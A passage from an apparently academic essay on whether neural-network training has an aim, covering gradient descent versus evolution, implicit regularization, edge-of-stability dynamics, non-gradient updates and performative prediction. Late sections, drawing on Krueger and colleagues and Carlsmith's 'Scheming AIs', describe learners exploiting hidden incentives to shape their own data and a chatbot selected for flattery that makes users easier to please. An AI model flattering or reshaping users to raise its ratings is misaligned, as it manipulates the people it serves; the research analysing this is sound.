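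One difficulty is deciding what counts as an output. If it is a single token, the model acts many times in each answer and its outputs change its inputs. If it is the whole answer, the model acts once and receives its reward, which makes the task a bandit problem. Both descriptions fit the same training program. Butlin treats the whole sentence as the output when he discusses translation systems that compare several complete sentences before choosing one. The case is clearer when a model learns to fix software by opening files, running tests and reading the results. Opening the right file brings no reward by itself, but the model can't repair a fault it hasn't found, so opening the file plays the same part as opening the door.

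It also follows that a model can have goals behind only some of its behaviour. Butlin says that a system becomes an agent gradually, as the right kind of learning explains more of what it does. A model might apologise for its mistakes because people in its pre-training texts do, and run tests before submitting its work because that led to higher rewards. On his account, only the second habit is aimed at anything. If developers then train a smaller model to copy the larger one's answers, as they often do, the smaller model picks up both habits, but on his account neither is aimed at anything in the smaller model. That is hard to accept if we care about goals because of what they lead a system to do.

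### How closely training resembles evolution

The line-fitting problem shows how natural selection and gradient descent differ. To solve it by something like natural selection, a developer could start with ten lines with different weights, delete the five that fit the data worst, copy the other five with small random changes, and repeat. The program would need to rank the lines but wouldn't need the slope of the error. Gradient descent keeps one line and moves its weight from 1 to 1.5 without first trying 1.5 or any other nearby value.

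This is a problem for the idea that training confers functions exactly as evolution does. A heart has its function because of what earlier hearts did, but no earlier weight of 1.5 did anything. The parallel is closer at the end of the run, when the weight stays near 2 because a weight near 2 fits the data and leaves almost no gradient. It is also closer in REINFORCE, which makes an answer more likely after the policy has given it and earned a reward. Butlin admits that the analogy is imperfect, but he needs only the claim that feedback determines which features last, and this is true of gradient descent.

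A second difference favours ascribing an aim to training. The loss is written down explicitly, whereas biologists have to infer fitness from who survives and reproduces. In the prisoner's dilemma, each type's fitness changes as the population changes, which is why mean fitness can fall. In the line-fitting problem, the loss function stays the same as the weight changes, so a small enough step lowers the loss whenever the slope isn't zero. Okasha complained that type 2 thinking leads people to expect steady improvement, but in an ordinary training run that expectation is usually correct. Training may even have a unity of purpose that evolution lacks, because at each step one loss determines the gradient for every weight.

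Someone who thinks only the products of training have aims should concede most of this. Type 2 talk does fit training better than it fits evolution, at least when the objective stays fixed. (If developers train two policies against each other with the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma, each update can make a policy better at exploiting the other, and both can end up with a payoff of 1 instead of 3.) But a description can be useful without being literally true, and Okasha's other worry still applies, because a gradient is no more forward-looking than natural selection.

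This unity also holds only within a single stage of training. Okasha draws on work about human agency. According to that work, as Veit quotes it, agency requires unity of purpose over time as well as at a single moment, because much of what people do makes sense only as part of a longer project. A language model's training is a longer project, in which pre-training prepares the model for reinforcement learning, but the developers' plan connects these stages, not the update rule. The update rule lowers one loss until the developers replace that loss with a reward, and then it raises the reward.

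Butlin remarks that every real form of learning is a product of natural selection or design, and so has a function. The function of gradient descent is presumably to lower whatever loss it is given, since people designed it for that and kept it because it works. Like the heart, though, it has a function without having a goal. To have a goal in Butlin's sense, an update rule would have to result from learning that was sensitive to instrumental value, and programmers usually write update rules by hand. They could instead train one by reinforcement learning over many complete training runs, so that it came to take certain early steps because those steps made later ones more effective. That update rule would have a goal by Butlin's test.

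## Whether training minimises any single quantity

If training has an aim, the obvious candidate is a low value of the loss its developers wrote. The view that a tendency towards a target is enough for an aim requires such a target to exist. In the small examples the target was easy to find, because one weight moved down the slope of one fixed function. Real runs take long steps, use random batches and, in reinforcement learning, often apply updates that aren't the slope of any loss. They might lower the written loss, some other quantity, or no single quantity.

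### The path of a finite step

Each step of gradient descent goes in a straight line, although the slope changes along the way. A path that adjusted its direction continuously would follow the slope exactly. Mathematicians call such a path gradient flow. Barrett and Dherin (2020), in *Implicit Gradient Regularization*, showed that gradient descent with a moderate step size h stays closer to gradient flow on a slightly different function:

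modified loss = L + (h/4) × (length of the gradient of L)²

We can check this on L = w²/2, whose slope is w, with step size h = 0.1. One step of gradient descent takes w to w − 0.1w, or 0.9w. Gradient flow on L for time h multiplies w by e^−0.1, or 0.9048. The modified loss is w²/2 + 0.025w², which has slope 1.05w, so gradient flow on it multiplies w by e^−0.105, or 0.9003. The extra term removes most of the gap between gradient flow and gradient descent. Barrett and Dherin prove that the gap after one step is of order h² for L and of order h³ for the modified loss.

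The extra term penalises steep places and vanishes wherever the gradient is zero, so both functions have the same global minima. But a large network usually has many settings of its weights that fit the data equally well, and the penalty can affect which one training reaches. For example, if a network outputs the product of its two weights, u and v, and the target is 2, every pair whose product is 2 fits perfectly. From u = 0.5 and v = 3, gradient flow on the squared error ends at about (0.660, 3.031), while gradient descent with a step size of 0.05 ends at about (0.661, 3.027). Barrett and Dherin experimented with a network of this form and found that larger steps led to minima with smaller weights, where the loss surface is flatter. They also deliberately added the penalty to the loss of an image classifier, and its accuracy on new images rose.

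*Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026) points out that a full-batch update (one that uses all the data) exactly equals the written gradient times the step size. The penalty in the modified loss appears only when we compare the update with a smooth path that the computer never follows, so we can't yet conclude that gradient descent really aims at the modified loss. The written loss gives the rule for each step, while the modified loss summarises where many steps lead. The tendency view can use either as a target, but the modified loss depends on the step size h, so a developer who changes h also changes that target a little.

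Later papers extended the analysis to other update rules. *Implicit regularisation in stochastic gradient descent* (2023) describes a separate modified loss for each random batch, and *On the Implicit Bias of Adam* (2023) gives a similar analysis for Adam. These results assume fairly small steps, but developers often use larger ones.

### Training at the edge of stability

In the line-fitting loop, the curvature of the loss, which is the rate at which the gradient changes, is 5. Each step multiplies the distance to the minimum by 1 − 5h, so the weight alternates between two values forever when h is 0.4 and moves further from the minimum with each step when h is 0.5. In general, gradient descent on a bowl-shaped loss is stable only if the curvature is below 2/h. With many weights, the curvature differs by direction, and researchers call the largest value the sharpness.

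*Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021) reported that in full-batch training, the sharpness typically rises to about 2/h and then hovers there. The loss goes up and down from step to step but falls in the long run, although we might have expected training to work only where the sharpness stays below 2/h.

In a typical run from *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024) trained an image classifier with a step size of 0.01, so the sharpness limit was 200. The sharpness reached this limit at about step 2,900. The weights then swung back and forth along the sharpest direction, more widely each time, and the loss rose. But the sharpness soon dropped below 200, the swings shrank, and the cycle began again. From about step 3,600, the weights swung in two directions at once.

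The network with two weights shows how swings can bring the sharpness down. At the minimum where gradient flow ends, the sharpness is 2(u² + v²), or 19.2. Gradient descent with a step size of 0.12 can't settle there, because it can settle only where the sharpness is at most 16.7.

| Steps taken | u | v | Output | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 3.00 | 1.50 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.86 | 3.06 | 2.63 | 0.40 |
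| 4 | 0.29 | 2.78 | 0.80 | 1.45 |
| 5 | 1.09 | 2.86 | 3.12 | 1.25 |
| 8 | 0.55 | 2.46 | 1.34 | 0.43 |
| 9 | 0.93 | 2.55 | 2.38 | 0.14 |
| 12 | 0.76 | 2.48 | 1.89 | 0.01 |

The loss rises almost sixfold before it falls. The update to v is proportional to the error times u, and u is large when the output is too high and small when it is too low. Each decrease in v is therefore larger than the increase that follows. The fourth step, for example, lowers v by 0.23, and the fifth raises it by only 0.08. The run ends near u = 0.80 and v = 2.49, where the sharpness is 13.7 and the steps are no longer too long. In a large network the sharpness then tends to rise again, which Cohen and colleagues do not explain, and the cycle repeats.

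They deal with the swings by averaging them out. If the swings have an average squared size of σ², the average gradient contains an extra term that pushes the weights towards lower sharpness:

average gradient = gradient of L + ½σ² × gradient of the sharpness

Cohen and colleagues then choose the σ² that keeps the sharpness from rising past 2/h, and they call the resulting smooth path the central flow. Suppose the steepest way down the loss is (3, 1) and the gradient of the sharpness is (0, 2). Then σ² is 1, so the extra term cancels the second coordinate and the path goes in the direction (3, 0). The loss falls at a rate of 9h instead of 10h, because the path leaves out the part of the movement that would have made the network sharper. They prove that the loss never rises along the central flow.

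This supports the tendency view, because full-batch training at the edge of stability still has something like a target, which is low loss within the region where the sharpness is at most 2/h. But the result describes only the averaged path, and the actual weights oscillate around that path at a higher loss. Cohen and colleagues suggest in a footnote that one could regard the central flow as the "true" training process and gradient descent as a noisy version of it that takes less compute. Someone who takes the process to be the steps the program actually performs can reasonably disagree.

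The edge of stability also gives the tendency view an aim that its supporters may not want to accept. The sharpness returns to about 2/h whenever it moves away, and if a developer cuts the step size mid-run, the sharpness climbs to the new limit. By the test of returning after a disturbance, training aims at a sharpness of 2/h, although nobody wrote this into the loss. The 2021 paper says that gradient descent is "trying" to increase the sharpness further. The quotation marks are the paper's own and seem appropriate, since the sharpness probably rises only because lower loss tends to lie in sharper regions.

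Regis and Chewi (2026), in *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling*, derive the central flow from a function of two successive settings of the weights. With m for the midpoint between them and d for half the gap, the function is:

Ψ = ½[L(m + d) + L(m − d)] − d²/h

For a loss of Sw²/2, where S is the curvature, Ψ is Sm²/2 + (S/2 − 1/h)d². In the model, training changes m in the direction that lowers Ψ and d in the direction that raises it. Training therefore doesn't minimise Ψ, even though Ψ describes the whole motion. The swings, measured by d, grow when S is above 2/h and shrink when it is below. Regis and Chewi extend the model to Adam.

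The mathematics of the central flow is still partly informal. Cohen and colleagues found that the flow becomes less accurate as the steps get longer and when the loss has large spikes. *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (2026) derives the flow more carefully by separating fast changes from slow ones, and examines how it can fail.

Training a large language model also involves random batches and the Adam optimiser. Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, tested pre-training runs of models with up to 787 million weights. At various points in a run, they replaced the loss with a simple approximation with fixed curvature, removed the directions in which it curves downwards, and simulated training on it with different step sizes. In one example the simulation stayed stable at 0.8 and 1.0 times the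 real step size and diverged at 1.2 times, which suggests the real run was close to the limit of stability. They found this closeness in most runs but not all. It disappeared when the step size became small enough, as it often does late in a run, and when the batches were small. A larger model, OLMo-2 7B, shows at least the rise in sharpness. *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (2026) reports that its estimated sharpness fell early in training, then rose through the rest of pre-training and the stage after it.

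### Noise from random batches

Suppose the developer of the line model typed 6 for the second data point, so that the loss is lowest at w = 2.8. Each step uses one of the two points at random, with a step size of 0.1. The first point takes w to 0.8w + 0.4, and the second takes it to 0.2w + 2.4. The gradient of the full loss is zero at w = 2.8, but the next step still moves the weight to 2.64 or 2.96, and the weight never settles. In the long run it is between 2 and 2.8 half the time, and in the much narrower range between 2.8 and 3 the other half. Its average is 2.8, but it is more often just above 2.8 than an equal distance below, because the two points' gradients differ less there and the noise is weaker.

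Chaudhari and Soatto (2017), in *Stochastic gradient descent performs variational inference, converges to limit cycles*, argue that batch noise makes training lower a different function from the written loss, which they call a potential. More exactly, training in their model lowers the average of the potential over all the values the weights might take, minus a term that grows as those values spread out. Longer steps and smaller batches strengthen this second term. They prove that the potential equals the written loss only if the noise has the same strength in all directions and at all weights. In the image classifiers they measured, nearly all the noise lay in about 1% of the possible directions.

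This potential is weaker evidence of an aim than it sounds. Chaudhari and Soatto define it by how often the weights take each value once training has reached a steady state, so the most visited values have the lowest potential by definition. We could define a similar quantity for any random process that settles into a steady pattern, including smoke in a closed room. The potential also describes a distribution of possible weights, while a developer has only one run.

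They also derive a result that fits the tendency view less well. When the noise is uneven, part of the motion doesn't lower the potential, and the most likely paths are closed loops. To look for these loops, they trained a small network on shrunken pictures of digits for 100,000 passes through the data and saved the weights after each pass. The weights showed slow, regular variation that random wandering wouldn't produce. However, the networks were small, and the proof assumes that the motion that doesn't lower the potential circulates without converging or spreading out. Even if the result holds for larger models, training can lower the loss a great deal before the weights start to circle.

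### Updates that follow no function

So far there has always been a written loss to start from. If someone writes down an update without one, a simple test can show that it isn't the gradient of any smooth function. For a smooth function of x and y, the rate at which the slope in x changes with y must equal the rate at which the slope in y changes with x. This means the function's matrix of second derivatives is symmetric, so an update whose matrix of first derivatives isn't symmetric fails the test.

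Suppose one player controls x and wants xy to be low, while another controls y and wants xy to be high. Each follows the slope with step size h, so x changes by −hy and y changes by +hx. The pair of updates fails the test because the change in x depends on y at a rate of −h, while the change in y depends on x at a rate of +h. With h = 0.1, the first three steps from (1, 0) lead to (1, 0.1), (0.99, 0.2) and (0.97, 0.299). Each step multiplies the squared distance from the origin by 1.01. After about 63 steps, the point (x, y) has circled the origin once and is about 1.37 from it.

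Shorter steps slow the outward drift but don't stop the rotation, and with infinitely short steps the pair goes round the same circle forever. No modified loss can describe this, because it would have to fall all the way round the circle and still return to its original value. The pair has no target even though each player has one, much as mean fitness could fall in the prisoner's dilemma although selection always favoured the fitter type.

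An update that fails the symmetry test can still have a target. Suppose x instead changes by −h(x + y) and y by h(x − y). The two rates are again −h and +h, so this update isn't a gradient either. But with the same step size it goes from (1, 0) to (0.9, 0.1), and every step multiplies the squared distance from the origin by 0.82, so the pair spirals in towards the origin from any start. On the tendency view this is enough for a target, because the process only has to end up in a particular place, not follow a slope.

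### Policy gradients that leave out a discount

A discount factor γ multiplies a reward t steps away by γ^t. In the gradient of the expected discounted reward, it reduces both the credit an action gets for later rewards and the weight of updates for actions late in an episode. *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?* (Nota and Thomas, 2019) showed that if developers keep only the first discount, the resulting update need not be the gradient of any function.

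In their example, an agent first decides whether to go on or stop, and if it goes on, it decides whether to take a reward of 1. One weight controls each decision, and when both weights are 0, each option has a probability of 0.5. With γ = 0.9, the true gradient is 0.1125 for each weight, while the version without the second discount gives 0.1125 for the first weight and 0.125 for the second. In that version, the value for the first weight changes with the second weight at a rate of 0.05625, and the value for the second weight changes with the first at a rate of 0.0625. These rates would be equal if both values were slopes of the same function, so no such function exists. This is harmless here because both updates still make the reward more likely, which improves the policy.

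Nota and Thomas also give an example in which training leads to a very poor policy. A single weight sets the probability p of choosing action A over action B in every state, and γ is 0, so each action gets credit only for its immediate reward. Always choosing A brings rewards of +1, −2 and +100, and always choosing B brings −1, +2 and −100. The last reward doesn't depend on the last action, so on average it doesn't move the weight. The first choice pushes the weight up by 2p(1 − p) and the second pushes it down by 4p(1 − p). So p falls towards 0 and the total reward towards −99, although always choosing A would earn 99. Always choosing B is also worse by the discounted measure, which counts only the first reward.

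An update to a single weight always passes the symmetry test, and in this example training does raise a function, the probability of choosing B. The run has as clear a tendency as any in the tendency view's own examples, but that tendency serves neither of the objectives the developers might have had in mind. Nota and Thomas chose γ = 0 for simplicity, but say that similar cases exist for ordinary values such as 0.99 when the episodes are long.

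They also looked at eight policy-gradient algorithms in a popular software library. All eight leave out the second discount, and only one of the eight papers behind them points this out. Some of the algorithms may still follow a function, because the complete algorithms differ in other ways. PPO and TRPO, for example, collect a batch of behaviour, hold it fixed and improve a function computed from it, so each batch has its own objective. The problem also disappears when γ is 1, since the update is then the true gradient of the total reward. It therefore doesn't arise when a language model receives one undiscounted reward for a complete answer.

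### Estimates that chase one another

Temporal-difference learning, the method DQN uses, also makes updates that do not follow the gradient of any single function. The target for each estimate includes the network's estimate for the next situation. That second estimate also depends on the weights, but the update treats it as fixed.

For example, suppose a program estimates the values of three states that follow one another in a circle, 1 to 2 to 3 and back to 1. There are no rewards, so all the true values are 0. Suppose also that γ is 0.9 and that each step moves every estimate a tenth of the way to its target. The update for state 1 depends on the estimate for state 2, but the update for state 2 doesn't depend on the estimate for state 1, which breaks the symmetry. If the estimates start at (1, 0, 0), one step takes them to (0.9, 0, 0.09). The third estimate was correct but is now wrong,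 because state 3 leads to state 1. Still, the sum of the squared errors has fallen from 1 to about 0.82, and it keeps falling until all the estimates are close to 0.

If the process instead moved round the circle in either direction with equal probability, the updates would be symmetric. *Temporal Difference Learning as Gradient Splitting* (2020) shows more generally that when the environment is reversible in this sense, and the estimates are a weighted sum of fixed features, the average update is exactly the gradient of a known function. Otherwise it is what the paper calls a splitting of that function's gradient, which is close enough to the gradient to explain why the method works. Nota and Thomas note that temporal-difference learning reliably converges with such linear estimates and data from the policy being evaluated. With neural networks it can diverge, so we can't assume that training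 has a target there.

*Target-Based Temporal Difference Learning* (2019) says that these updates do not correspond to the gradient of any objective, but that we can read each one as descent on a loss with a fixed target, which the program then resets to the latest estimate. On this reading, each step has a loss to lower, but the loss is a new function each time. We could say the same of the player who controls x in the xy game, so having a loss at each step is not enough to give the whole run an aim.

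### A run with several objectives

The objective changes between stages of a language model's training, so even if each stage has a good target, we can still ask what the aim of the whole run is.

The line model can also be trained in two stages, with a second data point of 4 in the first stage and 6 in the second. The weight goes to 2 and then to 2.8, which raises the first stage's loss from 0 to 1.6. No single function of the weight falls in both stages. The first stage would take a weight of 2.8 down to 2, and the second takes it from 2 up to 2.8, so the function would have to be lower at 2 than at 2.8 and also lower at 2.8 than at 2. Training doesn't minimise the sum of the two losses either, because that sum is lowest at 2.4 and neither stage ends there.

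If the developer runs the stages in the opposite order, the weight ends at 2 instead of 2.8. The result therefore depends on the objectives and on the schedule, which the developer chooses. In a large network, later stages may undo less of what earlier stages achieved, because billions of weights leave room to satisfy one objective without giving up another. For example, a network might learn to follow instructions and still predict ordinary text well. But this depends on the data and the length of each stage, and nothing in the update rule ensures that the earlier result is kept.

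The function that training effectively minimises can change even within one stage. Developers usually reduce the step size towards the end of a run, which shrinks Barrett and Dherin's penalty, raises the limit on sharpness and weakens the batch noise. The written loss stays the same throughout, which is a good reason to name it rather than one of the modified functions when describing what a stage of training tends towards.

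Someone who holds the tendency view can therefore say that a stage of pre-training tends towards low loss, with qualifications about step size and noise, but can't infer from this that the whole run has one aim.

### How to look for a target in a present-day run

Researchers could run the symmetry test on a real model without computing the whole matrix of second derivatives. They could nudge the weights in one direction, measure how the average update changes in another, and repeat the measurement with the two directions swapped. If the two results differed by more than the batch noise, the update would not be a gradient in the ordinary sense. With Adam, they would need to include the running averages as well as the weights, since both determine the next step. Adam also rescales each weight's step, so it could fail the test even when it steadily lowers the loss.

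A more direct experiment would start from many saved copies of the same run, disturb the weights of each one, and continue training with the objective, step size and data held fixed. The data would have to be fixed because a loss can also rise when the data respond to the model. If a quantity the researchers had named beforehand fell along the averaged path of every copy, the stage would have a target in the tendency view's sense. The clearest negative result would be a loop, in which the averaged weights and the optimiser's running averages returned to earlier values and then repeated the same path, because no quantity that depends only on them could fall all the way round. Cohen and colleagues have come close to the positive result for full-batch training, but they describe an equivalent of the central flow for random batches as an open question.

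## Whether training takes account of its own effects

A person who wanted a low loss would use any means that worked, whether improving the model or changing the data to make them easier to predict. In the line-fitting problem, only the first is possible, because the model's outputs can't alter the data points. But many systems in use affect their own data. A recommender learns from clicks on a feed it arranged, and a traffic forecast changes which roads drivers take. If training lowers the loss only by fitting such data better, and never by changing them, it is hard to maintain that training pursues low loss as an end, by any means that works.

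### A forecast that changes the event

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that predicts a borrower is likely to default may charge a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Developers usually deal with such effects by retraining, which means fitting the model again to the new data, deploying it and repeating. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes this as a cycle in which developers optimise the model, then the data shift in response.

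Perdomo and colleagues distinguish two properties a model can have:

- It is performatively stable if no other model would have a lower loss on the data that this model brings about. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) explains this as a model whose own data can't refute its optimality.
- It is performatively optimal if its loss on the data it brings about is as low as any other model would achieve on the data that the other model would bring about.

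Suppose a newspaper publishes a probability q that some event will happen, and the event then happens with probability f = 0.2 + 0.6q. The loss is the squared difference between q and the outcome, which is 1 or 0. On average it has two parts:

expected loss = (q − f)² + f(1 − f)

The first part measures how inaccurate the forecast is, and the second measures how uncertain the event is. Retraining sets each new forecast to the frequency that the previous forecast produced.

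| Forecast q | Resulting probability f | Inaccuracy | Uncertainty | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.0400 | 0.1600 | 0.2000 |
| 0.2 | 0.32 | 0.0144 | 0.2176 | 0.2320 |
| 0.32 | 0.392 | 0.0052 | 0.2383 | 0.2435 |
| 0.392 | 0.4352 | 0.0019 | 0.2458 | 0.2477 |
| 0.5 (the limit) | 0.5 | 0 | 0.2500 | 0.2500 |

When the forecast reaches q = 0.5, it is perfectly accurate, but the expected loss is at its highest. The loss is lowest, at 0.2, when q = 0 or q = 1. Either of those forecasts is wrong by 20 percentage points, but it makes the event easier to predict. The optimal forecasts are therefore 0 and 1, even though the stable one is 0.5.

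The loss rises because each round of fitting treats the data as given. At a forecast of q = 0.4, the event has a probability of 0.44. If we hold that probability fixed, the slope of the loss is 2(0.4 − 0.44) = −0.08, so gradient descent raises the forecast. The full slope, which includes the effect of q on that probability, is +0.04, so someone who wanted a low loss would lower the forecast. The two slopes have opposite signs at every forecast except 0.5.

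We can use this example to test for adaptation, which Kenton and colleagues treat as the mark of agency. We replace the event with one that has a 50% chance of happening whatever the newspaper prints. An agent that wanted a low loss would publish 0.5 for the new event and 0 or 1 for the old one. Retraining ends at 0.5 for both, so it fails the test.

The forecast in this example has an unusually strong influence on the event. Perdomo and colleagues prove that, for well-behaved losses, stable and optimal models lie close together when the influence is weak. For example, if the event's probability is 0.2 + 0.1q, the stable forecast is about 0.22 and the optimal one about 0.19, and their losses differ by only 0.001. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, stress that stable models can be far from optimal, and they offer algorithms that seek optimal models directly. A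 prediction method can thus take account of its own effects if its designers build that in.

Without such a design, the starting point can determine what happens in the world. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives the hypothetical example of a newspaper's AI that predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, while readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each turn out exactly right. Retraining leads to 10% if the starting forecast is below 60%, and to 90% if it is above 60%. The expected squared error is the same at 10% and 90%, so the loss does not favour the outcome depositors would prefer.

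### The same score as a reward

Now suppose the developer uses the negative of the same score as a reward, so that higher is better. A policy publishes 0.2 and 0.5 equally often. The average reward is −0.232 for 0.2 and −0.250 for 0.5, so a policy gradient makes 0.2 more likely, although 0.5 is the accurate forecast. If the policy can publish any number, with a little random variation around its usual forecast, the average update follows the full slope. The usual forecast then moves towards 0 if it starts at 0.4 and towards 1 if it starts at 0.6.

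Both methods can use the same forecasts and events. The supervised gradient measures how the loss would change if the forecast were different and the event stayed the same. The policy gradient compares the scores of different forecasts, and those scores reflect any effect the forecasts had on the event. Butlin's contrast between supervised and reinforcement learning depends on the same difference. However, the policy gradient doesn't predict a forecast's effect on the event. It makes low forecasts more likely only after the policy has produced them and they have scored well.

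Choosing a different standard scoring rule can't fix this problem. A strictly proper scoring rule gives a forecaster the highest expected score for reporting her real beliefs, provided that her report doesn't affect the outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for any such rule there are cases where the forecast does affect the outcome and the only accurate forecast doesn't score best. They also calculated the best-scoring forecasts for 948 random cases with five possible outcomes. The average distance between these forecasts and the probabilities they brought about was 0.10. With two outcomes, the best-scoring forecast under the squared-error score was often at or near 0 or 1. These calculations don't show how reliably a real training run would find the best-scoring forecasts.

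The reward also has to come from an outcome that the output could influence. If the developer scores forecasts of last year's events, the policy can't increase its reward by changing those events. A language model trained against a fixed reward model can't increase its reward by influencing people either, because its answers are scored without anyone acting on them. Training can then respond to an answer's effects on people only as far as the reward model predicts them.

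### Effects that pay off later

In the forecast example, the reward for a forecast includes that forecast's own effect. An output may instead make later data easier, in which case the benefit arrives after the update for that output. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied this case in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that an algorithm's own behaviour causes in its data. They call an incentive to cause such a shift "hidden" if a learner wouldn't learn to exploit it even with enough capacity and training.

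In one test, a learner predicts two random numbers that both average 0, so the best prediction for each is 0. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other will be exactly 0 at the next step. This adds at least 0.25 to the expected squared error at the current step but removes all the error from the other number at the next. Learners trained with stochastic gradient descent almost never did this.

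Their other test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous choice:

| Previous choice | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always raises the immediate reward by 0.5 and lowers the next step's reward by 1. An agent that always cooperates gets an average reward of 0, while one that always defects gets −0.5. Krueger and colleagues trained agents using REINFORCE with a discount factor of 0, so each choice got credit only for its immediate reward. The agents learned to defect, as the designers intended.

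The researchers then added an outer loop called population-based training, in which many learners train side by side and, at regular intervals, the program replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. The loss and reward formulas stayed the same, but with large populations and short intervals the learners often exploited the shift in both tests. The outer loop compares learners after some of their earlier choices have brought benefits, so a learner that has made its own data easier scores better and the program copies it.

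This explanation doesn't cover every case, because the agents also cooperated when the program compared them after every step. Krueger and colleagues suggest that the program was responding to a correlation in that case. An agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated on the previous step, so it is already receiving the benefit. When they used a different outer loop, which maximised the total reward over each interval, the agents cooperated only when the intervals were longer than one step.

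A similar correlation can produce cooperation without any outer loop. Q-learning keeps an average reward for each action and usually takes the action with the higher average. With a discount factor of 0, it still settled into mostly cooperating in 10 of 30 runs. When such an agent switches to defecting, only the first defection earns 0.5. The next ones follow other defections and earn −0.5, so the average for defection falls and the agent can return to cooperating. The agent learned to cooperate only when it started with a made-up memory of a bad defection and with its previous choice set to "cooperate". Otherwise it always learned to defect. So the way a learner averages its rewards can make it act as if it were investing in the future.

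To remove the incentive, Krueger and colleagues rotated the learners through separate copies of the environment, so that each learner's choices benefited a different learner. The unwanted behaviour fell nearly to the level seen without an outer loop, although with ten learners and an interval of one step it still occurred up to 20% of the time.

They also built a simulated news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing a user an article raised their interest in its topic, and users became more likely to return if they liked what they saw. With 20 learners and a comparison every 10 steps, population-based training improved accuracy faster than ordinary training and changed users' interests more. When the two methods were compared at the same accuracy, population-based training caused more change above 60% accuracy and less below it, so perhaps only fairly good predictors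 can benefit from changing their users. Rotating the learners didn't help here. The simulation guarantees that recommendations change users, so it can't measure how strong the effect is in real life, but it shows that the choice of learning method can make the effect stronger.

*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) defines an "incentivized episode" as the period over which training directly penalises a model for ignoring consequences. This period can't extend past the end of the run, since no update can depend on something that hasn't happened yet. It can also differ from the unit that developers call an episode, such as one conversation. Suppose each day an agent either takes 1 point for itself or leaves 10 points for the next day's agent. Always leaving the points would average 10 a day and always taking would average 1, but on any given day taking earns 1 more, whatever the previous agent did.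 As Carlsmith understands it, an agent trained with ordinary policy gradients therefore learns to take the point, though he describes his grasp of the details as hazy.

The same reasoning applies to flattery, which can raise an answer's rating. If a flattering answer also makes the user easier to please next week, an update based on that one rating doesn't reward the later effect. But if a company tries several versions of a chatbot for a month and keeps the one with the highest ratings, it may select a version that has made its users easier to please. Carlsmith mentions a similar outer loop, in which researchers try many algorithms and keep those that work best. He thinks such loops generally exert much weaker pressure than gradient descent.

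### Recommenders and recycled text

Recent work on recommenders describes several ways a system can shape its own data without doing so in order to lower its loss. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) explains how a system's mistake can persist. If the system underestimates how much a user likes some category, it rarely shows that category, so the user has few chances to click on it and the estimate stays wrong. A temporary campaign that shows the category more often can change the feed permanently, because the system learns from the new clicks. An agent that wanted accurate predictions would look for the missing evidence, but a recommender that only fits the clicks it gets does not, unless its designers make it try unfamiliar content.

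*The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) shows in a theoretical model that users' opinions can change even if the recommender gains nothing from the change. A user who clicks on everything ends up with a weighted average of his original opinion and the opinion in the recommended articles. If he starts at −1, the articles are at +1, and his original opinion has a weight of 0.7, he ends at −0.4. A user who gradually cuts down his use returns to his original opinion. Repeated exposure is therefore enough to cause the drift, so finding it in a real system would not show that training had aimed at it.

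*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) studies retraining when a model's predictions strongly influence the outcomes it predicts. In one example, a video platform gives more prominence to videos with a high predicted watch time, which raises their actual watch time. Suppose a video's actual watch time is 1 minute due to its quality, plus 1.5 times the predicted watch time. Starting from a prediction of 0, repeated retraining gives predictions of 1, 2.5 and 4.75 minutes, and they keep growing without limit. A penalty on large predictions can stop this. With a penalty of 1 in the paper's formula, each new prediction is half of what it would otherwise be, and the predictions settle at 2 minutes. This is more than the 1 minute due to quality, but if the influence is equally strong for every video, the predictions still rank the videos correctly by quality.

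Hardt applies similar mathematics to language models trained partly on text from their predecessors. In each round, a share λ of the text comes from the latest model and the rest from a fixed source of real text. With unlimited data and perfect fitting, each round multiplies the gap between the model's probabilities and the real ones by λ. If 90% of the text is synthetic, about 35% of the gap remains after ten rounds. The gap shrinks much more slowly if developers also keep all the old text. Once they have added far more text than they started with, halving the gap requires the total number of rounds to grow about a thousandfold.

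The most useful case for our question is the one with no real text, where each model trains only on its predecessor's output. Each model would have the lowest loss if its predecessor had repeated a single word, because such text is perfectly predictable. But in Hardt's model, each new model matches the previous one, so retraining doesn't move towards such text.

When data is limited, however, models trained on their own output do change. Hardt cites earlier work in which models repeatedly trained on generated text lost part of the original range of text. Chance alone can cause this. If a word has a probability of 1 in 1,000, a sample of 1,000 words has a 37% chance of missing it, and a model that fits the sample exactly will never produce it again. The text becomes more predictable and the loss falls without training steering towards that result, just as a gene can disappear from a small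 population without selection against it. A falling loss on text the model generated is therefore weak evidence that training has an aim.

Limited data can also mislead developers when users react to a model's predictions. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) consider an app whose existing and future users both react to its predictions. In the worst case, the existing users make the predictions come true while the wider population does the opposite. Rodemann and colleagues find a trade-off between changing the world by predicting it and learning from it.

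### Looking beyond the next step

Each update also affects later training by determining where the next one starts. Ordinary gradient descent computes an update without accounting for which weights would make later steps more useful.

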